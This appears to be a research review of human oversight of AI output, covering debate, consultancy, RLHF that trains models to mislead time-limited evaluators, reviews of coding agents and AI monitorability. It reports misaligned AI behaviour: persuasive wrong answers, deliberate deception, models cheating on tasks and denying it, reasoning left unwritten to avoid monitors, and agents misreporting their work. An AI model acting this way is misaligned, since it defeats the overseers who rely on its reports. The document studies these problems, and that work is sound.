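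Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a formal version of this, called debate, in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments, the consultant must defend one of two answers, chosen at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, which is closer to ordinary use, the model defends the answer it would have given anyway.

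### Early experiments with short stories

The first tests used questions about science-fiction stories, because judges were unlikely to know the answers already. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a story of about 5,000 words. Writers who had read the story supplied an argument for each answer, with supporting excerpts. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts, and adding the arguments brought no clear benefit.

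The writers had worked separately, so neither argument addressed the other's weaknesses. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges couldn't see the story, but the debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could quote short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, at a small cost in points for each extra round. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4. (The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so they did not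 fully randomise the comparison.)

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer left out important evidence. In 33% of those debates, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

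With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer version of GPT-4 and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so having more to read does not explain the higher accuracy of judges in debates. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

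### Checking a model that is usually right

People who review real AI answers usually know that the system is right more often than not, which makes it tempting to agree. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* by telling participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or the artificial language Lojban.

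In Study 1, the researchers gave 192 people four questions each, three that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked and answered again, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments that GPT-3.5 had written, one for each answer.

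Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% at the end. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with GPT-3.5's original answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase people's improvement overall. They did help on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the questions GPT-3.5 got right, the four-point overall gap implies a gap of about 16 points on the ones it got wrong.

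The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People who read both arguments also moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer in general, although the researchers saw no loss of accuracy on the questions the model had got right. The probabilities these people gave for their final answers were less accurate, probably because they had become less confident in a model that was usually right.

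Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, so the person may simply have agreed with it. In 40, people drew out contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

Study 2 gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on the same subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final estimates. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research on each answer.

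This guidance did not help. People with it scored 73% and people without it 74%, and their scores did not differ significantly on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Experts who reviewed the guidance for those questions judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than just after reading it, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. One participant who accepted a wrong answer said they had found no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one, and 20 minutes may not be enough for a non-expert to find an error in an answer about surgery.

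Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. That is plausible, but everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before researching, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have searched without it. A separate group of ten people researched without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

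Participants in Study 2 read an argument for only one of the two possible answers. They could see both answers throughout, so knowing that there was an alternative did not protect them.

### Knowing the answer or deferring to the model

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging. People who could chat with a language model did better on a set of exam questions than either people or the model alone. In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment's transcripts. They found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none.

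The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This can produce a higher score than either the person or the model gets alone, even if no one finds an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others, for a score of 55%. Suppose also that the model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers what they know and copies the model elsewhere, they score 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

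The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model, but was absent from a reading task in which people had too little time to finish the story and so could rarely have known the answer themselves.

### Debates about facts people already have views on

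Reviewers may also have their own opinions on the subject they are judging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Each session took about 11 minutes.

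Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy moved it from 61% to 60%. Much of the benefit came from people keeping answers that were already right. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debater and consultant. Its 507 participants, divided among five versions of the experiment, judged statements about scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. They were told not to look anything up. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and went from 51% to 49% with consultancy, although consultancy made people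 more confident.

The 16-point improvement with debate may be overstated. The debate group started below 50%, probably by chance, and people who are partly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores is probably a better guide to debate's effect.

Combining judges helped somewhat. Majority votes by groups of three people who had seen the same debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Having judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further gain. After a debate, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts and spend its remaining time on the others.

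### Right and wrong answers counted separately

The table separates cases where a single adviser was right from cases where it was wrong. Some figures are estimates from published totals. The last column gives accuracy in debates on the same kinds of question.

| Adviser | Judge's accuracy, adviser right | Judge's accuracy, adviser wrong | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultant (Michael and colleagues) | about 88% | 60% | 84% |
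| GPT-4 consultant (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-4o consultant (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 in conversation (Recchia and colleagues, Study 1) | about 82% | 38% | – |

In 2023, GPT-4 argued so unconvincingly for wrong answers that judges did better when it was wrong than when it was right. In the two later rows, people caught fewer than 40% of the adviser's errors. Rahman and colleagues' participants had been right 61% of the time before hearing from a consultant who was wrong, so its arguments substantially reduced their accuracy.

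These figures may also explain why Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing both arguments. At Rahman and colleagues' rates, people advised by a consultant who is right 70% of the time would have an accuracy of 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 70%, the same as with debate. If the consultant were right more often than that, one-sided advice would produce more right answers than debate, even though people would miss more of the errors. Recchia and colleagues' models were above that level, at 75%.

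Signal detection theory gives a fuller comparison. If debate is equally accurate whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, reviewers reject 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones after a debate, compared with 37% and 16% after consultancy. Sensitivity (d′) would then be about 1.05 with debate and 0.7 with consultancy, so debate would make reviewers better at telling wrong answers from right ones as well as more willing to reject answers. But if only 5% of answers were wrong, debate would still add about eight false alarms for each additional error caught.

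### How much argument a judge needs

Reading a full debate takes several minutes, so a shorter comparison would be useful if it worked as well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested AI judges on debate and on "double consultancy", in which the judge gets a separate one-sided case for each answer. On easy questions, accuracy was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the improvement came from seeing a case for each answer, and rebuttal helped mainly on hard questions. Judges were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two.

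*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also used AI judges and included a version of debate that stopped after a critic's first response to the answer. According to Carro and colleagues, the study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Results from AI judges may not carry over to people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate improved some AI judges and made others worse. The closest evidence on short comparisons by human reviewers is Parrish and colleagues' 90-second test, in which the arguments did not help.

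### When both arguments mislead

In all these experiments, one of the two answers was right. With real AI output, both may be wrong, particularly if they come from the same model. Two market forecasts might disagree about next year's sales but rely on the same wrong population figure. Neither side would dispute the figure, and their disagreement would draw the reviewer's attention away from it. If the rival answer is right in only half the cases where the first is wrong, a reviewer who picks the better answer 70% of the time will correct 35% of the errors. Adding judges won't help if they share the mistake. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven copies of one AI model were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

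Comparing answers also helps little if the reviewer can't check the disputed point. Khan and colleagues note that, without verified quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it. When they removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate. Quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments, much as Parrish and colleagues' workers did best with excerpts alone. A reviewer with little time may therefore gain more from seeing the strongest source passage for each answer than from reading two essays.

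Even when the evidence is available, the side with the right answer may argue badly. This was the most common reason Khan and colleagues' human judges chose wrongly after a debate. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, the model defending the true statement argued that a US ban in 1973 had restricted a functioning market for supersonic flights, but said Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, three years later. A careful judge could reasonably have counted that against it.

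Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When a lone consultant became more persuasive, the judges' accuracy fell. The result for debate may not hold if one side is much more skilled than the other, or if training has made a model better at defending wrong answers.

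## Time-limited judges and persuasive wrong answers

A model can get better at defending wrong answers without anyone training it to deceive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model to earn higher predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound convincing, this process rewards sounding convincing as well as being right.

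Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) published the first detailed demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They took outputs from the same models before and after RLHF and gave people a few minutes to judge whether each one was correct.

### The same models before and after training

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions, and evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

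The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. The other, more general reward came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they simulated a reviewer. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the official set.

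| Result | Reading, debate-based reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgements, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Misses, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models' accuracy barely changed. Wrong judgements include misses and false alarms. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates before and after are based on the same questions.

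The programming results suggest that evaluators became worse at telling sound programs from flawed ones, not just readier to approve everything. An additional approval removes a false alarm if the program is sound and adds a miss if it is flawed. The approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and the error rate by 14.4, so if the share of sound programs stayed the same, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to flawed ones. By a rough calculation from these figures, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.4, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 38%.

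With the debate-based reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, which made it a mistake whenever the model was right.

Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often called a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged "not sure", so these figures aren't true probabilities. A reviewer who chooses which outputs to reopen will probably start with the doubtful ones, so confident mistakes are less likely to get a second look.

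The extra mistakes don't seem to come from a lack of effort. Evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Evaluators used nearly all the time they had, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors they missed would have been caught with more time.

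### How the wrong outputs became harder to check

Before training, the reading model often undermined its wrong answers, for example by switching to defending the other answer partway through or by citing irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, their logical flaws were subtler, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators usually looked for first. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, which the flawed programs often passed. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the evaluator's tests exposed its error.

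The reward seems to have caused much of this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary RLHF. But this reward did not train the reading model to improve its explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so the models being compared differed in the quality of their arguments as well as the accuracy of their reward.

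Two features of the training make the results less surprising. The programming reward was designed to copy the evaluators' shortcuts, so training directly rewarded the model for exploiting them. The paper's summary of its training data also lists the question and answer options as the reading model's input, but not the passage. If the model didn't have the passage, it could have done little to become more accurate and could raise its reward mainly by arguing better. However, the paper also describes the trained model quoting from passages, so the summary may be incomplete.

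The experiment was also small. Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, but with so few people the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence from the reading task was stronger (p = 0.003 for each reward). Both models, with about seven billion parameters each, were tiny and weak by 2026 standards. There seems to be no published replication with newer models or new evaluators.

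Research on flattery supports the idea that human ratings can reward qualities other than accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become too flattering to be reliable. These cases show the same incentive, but not that errors became harder to find.

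### Accidental errors, selected errors and deception

Suppose an AI-written report gives the wrong sales figure for a company. The model may have copied the number from the wrong row of a table. This is an accidental error, and how easy it is to spot does not depend on the reviewer's habits.

Alternatively, the model may have failed to find the figure and given a precise number with a plausible citation, because the people who rated its outputs during training preferred such answers to admitting that it couldn't find the figure. In that case, training has selected for a kind of error that reviewers accept, and the model need not intend to mislead them.

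A deliberately deceptive model has the correct figure but reports a different one so that the reader will believe it. It might also adapt to the reviewer, for example by putting the false figure in an appendix that the reviewer rarely opens. By contrast, an error selected by training fits the habits of the people who rated outputs during training, so a reviewer with different habits has a better chance of catching it.

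The wrong figure looks the same to the reviewer in all three cases, and a model's behaviour often doesn't show which case it is. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A false denial looks like deception, but AISI doesn't necessarily mean "cheating" to imply intent to deceive.

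Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### Would a second look recover these errors?

Selection should make repeated inspection less useful, though this is an inference that Wen and colleagues did not test. When reviewers approve some flawed outputs and reject others, the approved ones include a higher share of errors that the reviewers can't see. If training favours outputs like the approved ones, the model's remaining errors should increasingly be ones that reviewers miss every time they look.

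Of every 100 errors, the mixed reviewer in the earlier example misses 30 on the first look, 20 because the reviewer cannot detect them and 10 by chance. A second look recovers about 29% of those 30 misses.

Now suppose training keeps only the kinds of error that got past this reviewer, in the same proportions. Of every 100 original errors, 20 unreachable and 10 reachable ones survive, so the unreachable share (d) rises from 20% to 67%. The reviewer misses about 71% of the new model's errors after one look and 67% after two, so the second look now catches only about 5% of the errors missed on the first. Real training doesn't remove every error that reviewers reject, so one round would probably have a smaller effect, but developers can repeat the process many times.

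The higher miss rates that Wen and colleagues found fit this inference, but also the opposite one. Code that is harder to read could raise the chance of a miss on each look without making any error impossible for the evaluator to find. A second look would reduce misses on the trained model's programs from 48% to about 23% if they were all stochastic, but would leave them at 48% if they were all deterministic. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because no evaluator saw the same question twice.

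The two tasks may differ in this respect. An evaluator who rereads a program and writes the same two or three simple tests will see it pass again. The evaluators in the pilot avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers, so one unusual test might reveal more than another hour of the usual ones. In the reading task, people had three minutes to read a passage that takes about fifteen. They must have missed some errors because they never reached the relevant paragraph, and a second look that continued from where the first one stopped could catch those.

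Sending the output to another reviewer may not help much either. Two evaluators' verdicts on the programs had a correlation of 0.63, while an evaluator's verdict and the correct one had a correlation of 0.49. If evaluators had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between their verdicts would have been about 0.24, which is 0.49 squared, so they were fooled by many of the same programs. A rival argument might expose some of these errors if its writer doesn't tend to make the same mistakes.

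Research on lies told by people gives another reason to doubt the value of rereading. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether written statements were true and did no better than chance. A possible explanation comes from a 2011 analysis by Hartwig and Bond, cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026). They concluded that people mostly rely on valid signs of lying, but that these signs are weak. If they are right, even a careful second reading of a false statement supplies little new evidence. Checking the facts against a source doesn't depend on such signs.

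No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of the same person taking a second look at the same deliberately deceptive AI output. *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. On four of its six problem sets, five people with three minutes per answer trusted misleading answers more than a larger group with 30 seconds did. However, both groups were judging whether the reasoning seemed plausible, not whether the answer was correct.

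Researchers could test this inference directly by showing reviewers outputs from a model before and after RLHF, each output twice, and estimating d as Li and colleagues did. If the inference is right, d should be higher for the outputs produced after RLHF. Adding a third set of outputs, from a model instructed to mislead, would show whether deliberate deception is even harder to catch on a second look.

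### Less written reasoning to re-examine

A second look can also examine the reasoning behind an answer. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a reviewer who can read those steps may find where an argument goes wrong, but only if the model wrote down the steps that matter.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to tests that AISI published in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models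 do this in ordinary use.

The reasoning that models do write may also be less useful to a reader. According to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, an independent review found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret" (quoted in The Stack, a technology news site). In AISI's evaluations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

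Narayan thought it was too early to say whether later models would follow the same pattern. In the December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their main concern is automated monitoring of AI agents, but missing reasoning steps are a problem for human reviewers too. If a model works out a sales forecast without writing down its assumptions, a reviewer can't find a faulty assumption by rereading the forecast. They would have to rebuild the calculation from the source data, which takes much longer.

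## Human review of coding agents' work

A reviewer can check a program without rebuilding the calculation behind it by running it on an input whose correct result they already know. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, edit and run code largely on their own, often deliver work that has already passed some automatic checks. A silent defect is an error that these visible checks do not expose. To find one, a reviewer usually needs diagnostic evidence, such as a test output that would differ if the error were present.

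In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people find silent defects when they can re-examine a coding agent's work however they like. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the checks in two, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the requirements. Their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

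Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They readily identified the visible failures, although Dissanayake and colleagues give no exact rate. The paper doesn't report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so readers can't calculate d′. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were flawed, and people may check less carefully at work, where most code is sound.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether code still had a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

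### Why repeating a check may not help

In one task, the agent wrote a function to total each gym member's bill. The function was supposed to add approved charges, ignore cancelled ones and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. The made-up amounts below show which tests could reveal the defect.

| Test input | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
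| $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The function always gives the same output for the same input, so someone could run the first two tests ten times each without finding anything wrong. A single test with a refund reveals the defect, and reading the code with refunds in mind could also reveal it.

Nine of the 12 people who had this task with the silent defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", and only a test in which one class started exactly when another ended would show the difference. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task, compared with 6.1 on the billing task.

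Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| How far the review got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced diagnostic evidence but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Produced diagnostic evidence and fixed the defect | 26 |
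| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced diagnostic evidence, and in only two of the other 36. Lack of effort explains few of the misses, since people went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Some asked the agent to "check" its own code but left it to decide what to look for.

People improved with practice, feedback or both. After the third task, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. They produced diagnostic evidence somewhat more often, and when they had it, they recognised the defect in 19 of 20 tasks, compared with 11 of 15 before. Their confidence predicted whether they were right no better than before.

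Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people, but the bursts of frequent targets in baggage searches had a similarly brief effect.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself.

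### Reviewing a record of the agent's actions

Reviewers often have to check an agent's answer by reading a record of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three experiments with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

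In the first, people gave the agent several tasks at once. They could watch its browser, read its plan and a list of its actions, and look through screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent estimated the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. In another task, a participant trusted a log entry listing three items added to a shopping basket, although the agent had added only two. People found the records long and repetitive, and some noticed warning signs but decided not to investigate.

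The second experiment tested three shorter summaries of the agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a "specification", which listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. People took longest with the specification.

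People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right. An agent that plans to look up a ticket price on the official website may still read the wrong row of the price list, and a flowchart of its process would look the same whether or not it made that mistake.

For the third experiment, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are derived from the published percentages and average ratings.

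| Result | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Misses, of 24 wrong answers | 11 | 11 |
| False alarms, of 24 correct answers | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not reduce misses at all. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

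One likely reason is that the interface relied on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the requirement got a green tick. The links helped people find the agent's evidence sooner but added no independent evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may also have raised people's confidence. Participants could also use the web with either interface, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed any difference in accuracy. With so few participants, the gain in speed could also be due to chance.

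### Machine-written critiques

A reviewer can also start from another model's list of suspected errors. That model has already inspected the code, so the reviewer is taking a second look, with the list as new information.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compares human code reviewers with ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in answers written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the answers, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, but they also made many more false or trivial criticisms. CriticGPT made fewer of these than ChatGPT.

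Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false criticisms than CriticGPT produced by itself. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

McAleese and colleagues also compared second looks with and without a critique. They used answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most were not about code. Second contractors working without help gave 6% of such answers a much lower rating. When CriticGPT had flagged a problem and the second contractor could read its critique, the figure was 24%. But the answers CriticGPT flagged were probably worse on average, so the critique may explain only part of the difference. Contractors may also have accepted some false criticisms.

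A later experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. In it, 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted bugs and other quality problems. They did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review written by GPT-4. They found a median of half the planted problems in both cases. GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the problems on average, so developers who started from them found few others.

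GPT-4 found 42% of the problems. Developers who were given its reviews would have found about 71% if they had also found half of the rest, but they mostly looked at the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. Developers who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines (484, compared with 371). GPT-4's reviews led people to report more minor issues, but didn't save time or make them more confident.

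In a third version of the experiment, the supposedly automatic review listed every planted problem. Developers kept nearly all of its comments but still saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The experiment didn't test whether developers would reject false comments, because the researchers had written only correct ones.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own, but developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred a tool that showed AI-written reviews at the start to one that waited for their questions. The study did not measure how many defects they found.

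Current models find many more bugs than GPT-4 did, but no controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how much their critiques help people find bugs. Randomised trials at Meta, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), measured review time instead. When reviewers could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Hiding the fixes unless a reviewer opened them removed the delay. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of fatigue and undue trust among people reviewing AI-written code.

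AI reviewers and people often notice different things, so they should complement each other. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same code. About 40% of the additional issues it raised were worthwhile.

However, running the same AI reviewer again may add little. In a small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a function used the wrong method to estimate values between known rates, but nothing in the code showed which method was required. In all five reviews, an AI reviewer missed the planted error, raised some other issue, and declared the code correct. Like the people who reran the billing example, the reviewer needed new information, in this case the missing requirement.

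### More code than people can review

Developers must apply these methods to a growing amount of code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Most survey questions were about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the product.

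Among developers who had reviewed code before AI tools became common, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Many also reported larger code changes, more pressure to review quickly and less thorough reviews. Forty percent said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. These are developers' impressions, so they don't measure how many defects reviewers missed.

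People who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Most users still thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Faster reviews may not shorten the queue if AI also helps colleagues submit more code.

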